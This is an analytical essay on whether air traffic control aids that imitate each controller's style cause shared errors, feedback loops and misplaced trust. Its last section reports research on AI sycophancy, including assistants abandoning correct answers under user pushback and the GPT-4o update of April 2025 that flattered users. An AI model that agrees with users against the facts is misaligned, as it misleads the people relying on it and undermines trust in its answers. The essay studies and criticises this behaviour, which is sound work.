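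Without an aid, controllers change how they work. Westin notes that they learn from difficult situations, watch colleagues and try new methods. A controller who accepts a familiar solution to a conflict tries nothing new on that conflict, so a matching aid might slow this learning even if it never makes anyone's habits worse. No experiment with controllers has measured this.

### What happens when people and models learn from each other

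The best evidence on such loops comes from laboratory tasks unrelated to aircraft. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

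The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers gave it correct labels and flipped 3% of them, its bias stayed at 3%. When they gave it random labels with the same 3% tilt, it classified every array as more sad. A model that can't find a reliable pattern does best by always predicting the more common answer.

Controllers' choices of left or right are similarly noisy. If a controller turns aircraft right in 60% of crossings for no particular reason, a model that outputs the most likely choice will advise a right turn every time. This consistency helps when the user's rule is good, as it did with the formulas fitted to clinicians, but here it would make a slight preference into a fixed rule.

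Glickman and Sharot then asked a new group of 50 people to judge arrays. After each answer, participants saw the network's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, their initial answers drifted toward "more sad", from 49.9% at baseline to 61.4% in the last block. No such drift appeared in a parallel chain in which people learned from other people's answers.

Part of the effect came from the label, since the rate in the last block was only 55.3% when participants believed that the network's answers came from a person. This is a reason to expect an aid to influence people more than a colleague with the same habits would, at least if they think well of software. The controllers in the MUFASA follow-up may not, since they slightly favoured the human adviser in a questionnaire.

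The same process can improve judgement. In another task, 120 participants estimated the percentage of moving dots that were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised participants' average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the measured influence of the two algorithms was equal. Asking controllers whether an aid has changed their habits is therefore unlikely to show whether it has.

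These results also suggest that 20% per advisory is too fast. In the face task, participants moved about three quarters of the way from their baseline to the network's rate in roughly 275 trials. If each trial closed a constant share of the remaining gap, that share was about half a per cent. At that rate, the aid that advises halfway would need some 280 accepted advisories to halve the gap, rather than the seven in the illustration. The comparison is rough, since a snap judgement about faces is very different from a controller's choice of margin, and a controller with 20 years' experience might change even more slowly.

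The face experiment also ran the loop only once, from one group through a network to another group. The evidence on repeated retraining comes from simulations of content recommendation systems. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes how such systems reinforce a user's existing preferences by suggesting items similar to those the user has already chosen.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017) simulates users who pick one item at a time from a recommended list, knowing only imperfectly how much they would like each. In the simulation, training on choices that recommendations had already influenced made users behave more alike than recommendations matched perfectly to their tastes would have, without making them better off. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for such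 simulations, repeats the exercise with models trained once and with models retrained repeatedly on choices they had already influenced.

Personalised suggestions can make people more alike because recommenders commonly predict one user's taste partly from other people's choices. A group model in air traffic control would have the same effect, and the Swedish controllers in MAHALO may already have received advice shaped largely by Italian solutions. But simulated users follow whatever rule the researchers give them, so these studies show that a feedback loop can make users more alike, but not how strongly it would affect professionals.

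In 2017 Westin called for longitudinal studies of how conformal automation affects people. None seems to have appeared. MAHALO, the largest experiment since, held its manual session before the advisories, as MUFASA did. That order suits building a model, but it can't show whether the advisories changed how anyone works unaided.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) says a proper test would need to record the recommendations shown, the users' reactions, and the retraining on those reactions at every turn of the feedback loop. Most existing datasets record choices without the recommendations that preceded them. An air traffic aid could log all of this fairly easily. Asking controllers to solve some conflicts before they see the advisory, as Glickman and Sharot did with faces, would reveal any drift in the controllers' own solutions.

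### Colleagues with different habits

A habit that is harmless for one controller can still cause trouble for a colleague. En-route controllers work in pairs, one handling the immediate traffic and the other planning ahead, and Westin stresses that the frequent handovers between them depend on a shared understanding of the situation. Training therefore tries to harmonise working styles, and an aid that matches each person individually works against that.

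In the MUFASA follow-up, seven participants habitually passed behind and four passed in front. If two of these eleven were paired at random, there would be a 51% chance that they had opposite habits, which gives a rough idea of how often styles would clash.

A handover might still go smoothly if both controllers' habits led to the same traffic picture. In one of MUFASA's four conflicts, 94% of recorded solutions ended with the same aircraft passing ahead, whichever aircraft the controller had moved, but in another the figure was 64%. The awkward cases would be conflicts that are half solved at the handover. If the aid then switches to the newcomer's personal model, it might propose passing ahead when the first controller has already begun a turn to pass behind. Keeping the first controller's model avoids this, but gives the newcomer unfamiliar advice when he or she knows least about the traffic.

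Westin considers conformal automation poorly suited to work that depends heavily on teamwork. He points to the flight deck, where standard procedures and identical systems have traditionally worked well. He also notes that standard methods make it easier to estimate how much traffic a sector can handle. To keep some individuality, he suggests a display that shows every safe option and lets each controller choose.

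### One adviser for everyone

Giving all controllers the same optimised advice would make handovers easier and remove many personal quirks, which is a large gain if the advice is good. But if the score used to optimise it leaves something out, as MAHALO's apparently left out workload and the next sector, every controller who follows the advice will neglect the same thing. Colleagues would also be less likely to notice, since they would all be used to the same solutions.

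Uniform advice can also prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to correct it. Controllers who wait find out how often predicted conflicts disappear by themselves. If every controller follows advice to turn aircraft eight minutes before a predicted conflict, nobody sees what would have happened without the turn, and the records contain only successful early turns. An adviser retrained on those records would have no basis for proposing waiting, even if waiting were better.

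Variety among controllers is valuable here because it lets people compare methods, but that doesn't require every controller to keep a private style. An organisation could let different groups use different margins or timing for a while and measure the results. Giving each controller a matching aid also preserves variety, but it only keeps existing habits in place unless somebody compares them.

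## Can an aid that shares its user's habits catch the user's mistakes?

Controllers who all follow the same advice may all overlook the same thing, and so may a controller and an aid that imitates that controller. An aid can check a controller's plans as well as supply solutions. If a controller plans a turn that leads toward a third aircraft and the aid proposes something else, the controller may look again. If the aid proposes the same turn, it doesn't prompt a second look and may make the controller more confident in the turn.

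### The chance that both are wrong

Let p be the share of conflicts in which the controller's own solution would be unsafe, and q the share in which the aid's would be. If the two err in unrelated cases, both are wrong in p × q of the conflicts. The error correlation, ρ, measures the degree to which they err in the same cases, and the general formula is

P(both wrong) = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

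This rearranges the definition of a correlation. For each conflict, the controller and the aid each score 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The product of their scores is 1 only when both err, so its average is the chance of a joint error. Subtracting p × q gives the covariance, and dividing that by the product of the two standard deviations gives ρ.

The table uses invented error rates. The controller errs in 2% of conflicts throughout.

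| Aid's error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of the controller's errors that the aid repeats | Conflicts per 1,000 in which only one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.04% | 2% | 39 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.02% | 51% | 20 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.20% | 10% | 116 |

If an aid errs five times as often as the controller, but its errors are unrelated to the controller's, the two will make a fifth as many errors in common as the controller and an accurate aid whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the controller's. The accurate aid shares fewer errors with the controller than the poor one does only when that correlation is below 0.08.

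These figures rest on the strong assumption that whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, the controller notices the disagreement and settles it correctly. Westin lists the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which killed 71 people, among the accidents to which improper reliance on automated aids contributed. One aircraft's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb while the controller told the crew to descend. The system's instruction was correct, but the crew followed the controller and collided with the other aircraft, which was descending on its own system's instruction.

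If controllers instead settle a fixed share of disagreements wrongly, the aid with a 10% error rate does worse than the matching aid once that share passes about 8.5%, and worse than no aid once it passes about 15.5%. A controller who always overruled this aid would be wrong in exactly that second share of disagreements, because the controller is at fault in 18 of the 116 disagreements and the aid in the other 98.

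Users might also understandably get into the habit of overruling an aid that makes errors. According to Westin's review of research on trust, trust in automation drops sharply after an error, and people tend to underestimate the automation's reliability while their trust recovers. The arithmetic therefore favours an accurate aid whose errors are unrelated to the user's, but not a poor aid merely because it is different.

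When an aid imitates one person, the correlation between their errors depends on why that person errs. Suppose half of the controller's 2% error rate comes from slips, such as misreading a heading, and half from a habit that fails in certain traffic, such as turning behind the crossing aircraft without checking what follows it. An aid that copied the habit perfectly would make only the habit's errors. Its error rate would be 1%, and the error correlation would be about 0.70. It would catch every slip but none of the mistakes that come from the habit. Comparing only the two error rates would show a clear improvement and miss this weakness.

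### Independent work still produces shared errors

Engineers have tested the assumption of independence on software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and a voting program takes the majority answer. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this by running 27 versions on a million test cases each, and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the versions, which came from two universities, were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input far more often than expected.

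Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The result is narrower than either side's rhetoric might suggest. It rules out independence for one problem, so several versions could still be safer than one, though by less than p × q implies.

Such a result can arise without shared training, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of conflicts are hard and 90% easy, and that a controller and an unrelated aid each err in 11% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones, or 2% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong in 0.13% of all conflicts, more than three times the 0.04% obtained by multiplying their overall error rates.

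Independence is also hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming it for software that must almost never fail. Testing a controller with an aid poses a similar problem. If each erred in 2% of conflicts, a trial of 300 conflicts would produce about three joint errors at a correlation of 0.5. The trial would probably produce none if the errors were independent, but it would probably also produce none at a correlation of 0.05, even though the joint error rate would be more than three times as high as under independence.

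Language models make enough errors for researchers to measure how often those errors coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 349 models on one public set of test results, 71 on another, and 20 that rated résumés. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. If each question had four options, wrong answers picked at random would have matched only a third of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better models do not necessarily make better checks on each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states the same concern in its title.

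*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows the effect on voting in a benchmark of legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models outvoting the best one may explain part of the shortfall. But if 15 models were each right only 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time, so correlated errors must have caused much of the shortfall.

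Nobody in these studies tried to make the programs or models alike. A personal model learns from its user's solutions, so its errors probably overlap with the user's at least as much as the errors of those programs or models overlapped with each other. No study has measured that overlap for a controller and an aid.

### Agreement raises confidence

People often fail to discount agreement from a source that resembles them, which makes shared errors more harmful. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in measured portions of food, such as a cup of yogurt. Participants then saw three other people's estimates, could revise their own, and bet on the accuracy of their final estimates. In a 2008 conference abstract with the same title, Yaniv and colleagues report that participants were more accurate when they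 received independent opinions but more confident when they received dependent ones, which agreed with each other.

Independent estimates tend to scatter around the truth, so combining them cancels out errors in opposite directions. The scatter makes people uneasy, however, and Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict. When an aid proposes the solution a controller has already planned, the two opinions may not be independent.

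In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people also use agreement to judge how good a model is. They recruited 301 people online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones on which people in a pilot study had been confident and had mostly agreed. The majority answer was right in 14 of these cases and wrong in 6.

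Lu and Yin gave different groups one of three models. All three were right in 14 of the 20 cases, but they differed in how often they matched the majority answer from the pilot. The last two columns below follow from how Lu and Yin set up the predictions, if the pilot majority stands in for a single user.

| Agreement with the majority | Model's accuracy | Cases in which majority and model were both wrong | Error correlation |
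|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 6 of 20 | 1 |
| 70% | 70% | 3 of 20 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 70% | 0 of 20 | −0.43 |

The model that agreed least with people was right in all six cases that most people had confidently got wrong. A user who settled every disagreement correctly would have made no mistakes with that model, but six with the model that always agreed.

Participants received no feedback on anyone's accuracy. In ten further cases, where people tended to be unsure, all three groups saw identical predictions from their models. When participants first disagreed with their model, those whose model had agreed with them most in earlier cases switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed least (p = .004, a medium-sized difference). The more a model had agreed with participants earlier, the more often they also ended up with its answer when it was wrong. Participants rated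 the model that had agreed most as more accurate, competent and reliable, though it was no more accurate than the others.

In a second experiment, 466 people learned how accurate the model had been in the first 20 cases, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant overall effect on reliance. People told the model was 80% accurate relied on it more than those told 50%. Among those told 80%, reliance was if anything lower when the model had agreed with them more. Lu and Yin suggest that people begin to doubt themselves when an accurate model often disagrees with them.

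In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement in cases where people felt sure made them rely on the model less, but only if they had also felt sure in the cases where they agreed. People therefore don't judge a model only by how often it agrees with them. This result is less secure than the first because Lu and Yin left out about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

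Publishing an aid's accuracy would correct only part of the problem, because a single accuracy figure measures how often the aid is wrong, not whether it is wrong in the same cases as the controller. A controller who saw only this figure would rely equally on two aids that are both 98% accurate, even if one repeated half of the controller's errors and the other almost none.

Speed-dating predictions by online workers also differ greatly from air traffic control, where controllers are trained and an alarm sounds when separation is about to fail. But these alarms are rare, so controllers get little direct evidence of an aid's accuracy and may instead judge it by how often it proposes what they would have done.

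### A poor suggestion can draw experts in

The best evidence on bad advice in aviation comes from pilots replanning routes around storms. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) assigned 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to three versions of a planning program, ten to each. In the first version, pilots drew routes themselves and the program filled in details such as fuel use. The second could also find a route on request, within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third did all this and suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

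Layton and colleagues designed one of the four cases so that the program's suggestion would be poor. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, and its suggested route passed between two severe thunderstorms that might merge.

| Version | Pilots who chose the poor route |
|---|---|
| Drawing only | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 |

A difference of three pilots between groups of ten would arise by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the table alone is weak evidence. The pilots' spoken reasoning, which Layton and colleagues recorded as they worked, is more informative. Layton and colleagues reject the explanation that pilots blindly trusted the computer. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion worked out at least two quite different routes in detail, compared with five of those who only drew routes. Several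 of them considered a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence over its last third, and went back to the suggestion without examining its dangers as closely. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

The program did not imitate pilots, and most pilots who worked without its suggestion avoided this mistake. The program and the pilots started out making largely different errors, but the suggestion seems to have led some pilots to make the program's mistake. The overlap between an aid's errors and its user's can therefore change after developers finish the aid, because advice can change what the user does. An aid that matches its user's style adds this effect to any errors the two already share.

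The clearest statistical result came from another case, in which all 30 pilots went north of a storm. Nine of ten in each group with access to suggestions took the program's route, compared with two of the ten who only drew their own routes (p < .004). Six of those who drew stayed farther from the storm. Building the route leg by leg made them zoom in where the shorter route passed close to the forecast storm, which led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong.

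One pilot who requested a route in this case said, "That looks like about what I would have in mind." He checked the weather, fuel and time, and accepted the route without exploring any alternative in detail. The route was reasonable, but his comment shows how a match with the user's own idea can end the search for something better.

The suggestions also prevented mistakes. In a third case, the southern route had strong headwinds, took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots who only drew their own routes went south, three of them without looking at the winds. Only one of the twenty with access to suggestions went south. Because the program chose routes differently from the pilots, it could check the winds, which busy people overlook.

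### What the air traffic trials left out

No comparable evidence exists for air traffic controllers receiving advice in their own style. In MUFASA, every advisory was safe, controllers knew this in advance, and the researchers didn't vary the aid's reliability. MAHALO's optimised advisories also aimed for more than the required separation. Nobody has established whether controllers would miss an unsafe conformal advisory more often than an unsafe unfamiliar one, and no later trial seems to have tested this.

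The MUFASA response times are consistent with either answer. Controllers took 4.5 seconds on average to respond to conformal advisories in busy traffic and 5.4 seconds in quiet traffic. For a colleague's solution, they took 5.8 and 6.1 seconds. When they were busy and the advice was familiar, controllers may have confirmed it efficiently, or they may have looked at it less carefully. The study included no unsafe advisories, so both would produce the same data.

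A direct test would need an unsafe advisory that resembled the controller's own solutions. Researchers could take a conflict that a controller always solves by turning one aircraft behind the other, add a third aircraft in the path of that turn, and have the aid propose the usual turn. Comparing this with an equally unsafe but unfamiliar turn would isolate the effect of familiarity.

The main obstacle is the number of controllers a trial would need. Suppose controllers miss 10% of unsafe unfamiliar advisories and 20% of unsafe conformal ones (both figures are invented). Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 200 unsafe advisories of each kind. If one advisory in 20 were unsafe and each controller saw 32 advisories, as in MUFASA, the trial would need about 250 controllers, and MUFASA had 16. Researchers could make unsafe advisories more common, but controllers would then learn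 to expect them and check more carefully than they would at work.

### Reasons to expect familiar advice to help

The most direct reply to these worries is Kirwan and Flynn's case for controller-like aids, which includes quicker checking and easier detection of malfunctions. A strange turn caused by a fault in the software or its data will stand out against the aid's usual behaviour. Unfamiliar aids lack this advantage because their normal proposals look strange too.

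The argument is strong in air traffic control, where most conflicts have several safe solutions and a difference between the aid's proposal and the controller's plan usually doesn't indicate a mistake. The aid in the first row of the table of error rates errs 2% of the time, independently of the controller. If it also proposed a different but safe solution in 400 of every 1,000 conflicts, about 439 of its proposals would differ from the controller's plan, and only one in 22 of those differences would involve a mistake by the controller. If it instead matched the controller's style in those 400 conflicts, about 39 proposals would differ and the controller would be at fault in half of them, so each difference would deserve attention.

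An aid would ideally share its user's style but not the user's errors. This is possible in principle, because a preference for passing one aircraft behind another is a matter of style, while the check for a third aircraft in the way is the same for every style. But this helps only to the extent that developers can separate the errors from the style, and a model that learns from a controller's solutions is trained on both together. Kirwan and Flynn's argument also covers only malfunctions that make the aid behave unusually, whereas an unsafe proposal that comes from the controller's own bad habit looks exactly as the controller expects.

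The controllers in MUFASA rejected about a quarter of their own replayed solutions, so familiarity did not make them accept everything. But rejecting a safe solution in favor of a slightly different one doesn't show that they could spot an unsafe one.

Westin also suggests that aids resembling humans may lessen automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. He explains in his review that people often expect automation they haven't used yet to be nearly perfect, but expect a human adviser to make some mistakes. A controller who thinks of an aid as something like a colleague might therefore check its proposals more carefully.

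Glickman and Sharot's face experiment offers some support, since a biased network influenced people less when they believed its answers came from a person. But Westin reports that people forgive a human adviser's errors more readily, so a controller could keep trusting a human-like aid for longer after it starts making errors. The MUFASA follow-up compared the two labels directly, but its five experienced controllers accepted almost all the advice under both, and none of it was unsafe.

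## How is a matching advisory like a sycophantic AI assistant?

Lu and Yin's participants trusted a model more when it had often agreed with them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT pose a similar problem because they often agree with users when they shouldn't. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. An air traffic aid that imitates its controller also repeats the controller's own view. Experiments on sycophancy are useful here because they include cases in which the user is wrong, which the controller trials left out. Their findings apply only partly to controllers, who want one of several workable turns, whereas chatbot users often want to know what is true.

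### How training on approval can teach agreement

To build an assistant, developers usually train a language model to predict text, then train it on example answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this last stage, people compare answers and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and adjust the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree with users.

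In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy by keeping the facts fixed and changing only what the user said. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often went along with a user who named the wrong author of a poem, even when they could name the right one.

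To find the cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and had GPT-4 label them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

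The preference model used for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. When a user had a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually strong, because Sharma and colleagues picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. Reinforcement learning also increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others, and the model was already sycophantic beforehand, so human ratings are only part of the explanation.

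Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, think that many researchers have measured the wrong thing. Agreeing with a user who is right is a correct answer, so they count only "inappropriate agreement", where the assistant endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They graded three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues sampled. In that collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the other two, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points.

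These gaps were often widest where the user was right, which weakens the theory that raters simply like flattery. A clear exception was the 23.4-point gap for users' invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. In the third collection, which sampled annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so the gap depends a lot on who rates the answers and what the developers ask them to judge.

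If most users in the training data are right, raters have good reason to reward agreement, but a model may learn to agree in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge. A personal model of a controller has the same weakness. Most of the controller's solutions are good, so copying them is usually right, and nothing in the data shows when not to copy them.

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, and the grading instructions these models follow can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model on such instructions produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for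 instructions that favoured the opposite value. The difference was small, even though the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce one. Twenty randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

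In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial together tipped the model toward sycophancy. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's earlier explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

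The more relevant lesson for air traffic control is how the update passed its checks. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines prohibited sycophancy.

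An air traffic aid could pass its trials in the same way, because acceptance and agreement ratings, like a thumbs-up, can favour a familiar solution over a better one.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. In one of three tests, they gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. Cheng and colleagues report that, across the three tests, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the tests gave 48, 51 and 47, and the Reddit members' rate was zero.

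They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the affirming version changed average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical version.

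| | Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801) | Own dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and described affirming models as "objective" and "fair". Those in the chat experiment said they were about 13% more likely to come back. Labelling a reply as coming from a person did not change its effect on their judgement, whereas the same kind of label halved the drift in Glickman and Sharot's face task. So it is unclear whether a controller would discount an aid's agreement because it came from software.

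None of these experiments had a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of being affirmed and being criticised, and don't show how far flattery moves people from what they would have thought on their own.

In another experiment, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 different settings, according to an abstract quoted on the website Human Progress. The AI model flattered participants and gave them more arguments for the side they already leaned toward, but on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the surveyed experts had predicted. One possible reason is that even a biased adviser mentions points the user hadn't considered. A matching advisory offers fewer new points, because it usually consists of a single solution that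 the controller already had in mind.

Political views may respond differently. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The paper was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it.

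Rathje and colleagues also separated the one-sided selection of facts from validation, which usually come together. The one-sided facts made people more extreme, and the validation made the conversation enjoyable. If the same holds for advisories, a familiar style could win acceptance without doing much harm by itself, and most of the harm would come from the controller never seeing better options.

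### Confirmation without information

Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this selection effect with a classic puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence and say how sure they were. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence, and participants guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two".

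| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating but none about the sequences, and 11.8% found the rule.

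When the chatbot was told to give sequences that fit a participant's guess, the sequences also had to obey the true rule, so it misled people only by its choice of examples. A participant who guessed "going up by two" and saw 8-10-12 got no evidence that the guess was wrong. Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they rightly became much less sure of their guesses.

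The differences in confidence are much clearer than some of those in discovery. The gap between the 8.4% and 14.1% discovery rates could easily be due to chance (p = .143). Dropout also varied, as 16.1% of people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

Batista and Griffiths explain the result with a model of a perfectly rational user who wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample. In an invented example, 100 users each think idea A is 70% likely and idea B 30% likely. In the model, people state an idea in proportion to how likely they find it, so about 70 users state A and 30 state B. Each user then sees example after example that fits the stated idea, until 70 people are nearly certain of A and 30 are nearly certain of B. The average belief in A is still 70%, so the group as a whole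 has learned nothing, but if A is true, 30 people are now nearly certain of the wrong idea.

A controller who sees only advisories in their own style gets the same kind of confirmation as the user of a sycophantic AI assistant. Every proposed turn may work, but the controller doesn't learn whether another would have worked better.

### How much agreement should count

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much an adviser's agreement should raise a user's confidence. The user is 70% sure of a yes-or-no answer. The adviser is right 80% of the time and works independently. The chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. When they agree, the user should therefore be 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%, sure.

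An adviser that copies the user agrees whether the user is right or wrong, so a user who was 70% sure before the advice should still be 70% sure after it.

Most real advisers fall between always copying the user and always judging independently. Suppose an adviser copies the user in some randomly chosen cases and judges independently in the rest.

| Share of cases in which the adviser copies | How often they disagree | How sure the user should be after agreement | After disagreement |
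|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 90% | 37% |
| 25% | 29% | 83% | 37% |
| 50% | 19% | 78% | 37% |
| 90% | 4% | 71% | 37% |
| 100% | never | 70% | – |

An adviser that sometimes copies the person it advises gives less informative agreement, but its disagreement is as informative as ever because it never disagrees when it is copying. So when an aid that nearly always matches its controller proposes something else, the controller should take that proposal as seriously as a disagreement from an independent adviser. But controllers may be most inclined to reject these advisories.

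Users who don't know about the copying will overestimate what they have learned. If they ask three times and treat each agreement as independent, their certainty rises from 70% to 90%, then 97%, then 99%, but they are still right only 70% of the time. This is a simple version of the spurious consensus that Yaniv and colleagues studied.

An air traffic aid can improve on simply copying the controller's solution if it computes the separation before showing its proposal. Suppose the controller's planned turn is unsafe 2% of the time, and the software's check misses 5% of unsafe turns and passes every safe one. If the aid proposes the same turn after checking it, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 2% to about 0.1%. This reduction comes entirely from the check, not from the match in style. It would be smaller if the check relied on the same wrong forecast as the controller.

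### Comparing the two cases

| | Matching advisory | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it matches | A way of acting, such as which aircraft passes behind | A belief, or the user's view of his or her own conduct |
| Why it matches | Developers choose this to raise acceptance | Mostly a by-product of training |
| What limits it | A computed separation check, if the aid has one | Often nothing |
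| Whether the user knows | Only if the developers explain it | Usually not |
| Who else may pay | The airline and the next sector | The other person in a dispute |

A matching advisory copies a choice of solution, while a sycophantic assistant copies a belief, and this difference strongly favours the advisory. Two controllers can turn different aircraft and both be right, but if two people disagree about who wrote a poem, at least one of them is wrong. When a conflict has several equally good solutions, matching the controller's choice saves time without making the solution worse. The advantage disappears when the controller's habit depends on a mistaken belief. If a controller always turns behind the crossing aircraft because "there's never anyone following it", an aid that recommends the same turn endorses that claim about traffic.

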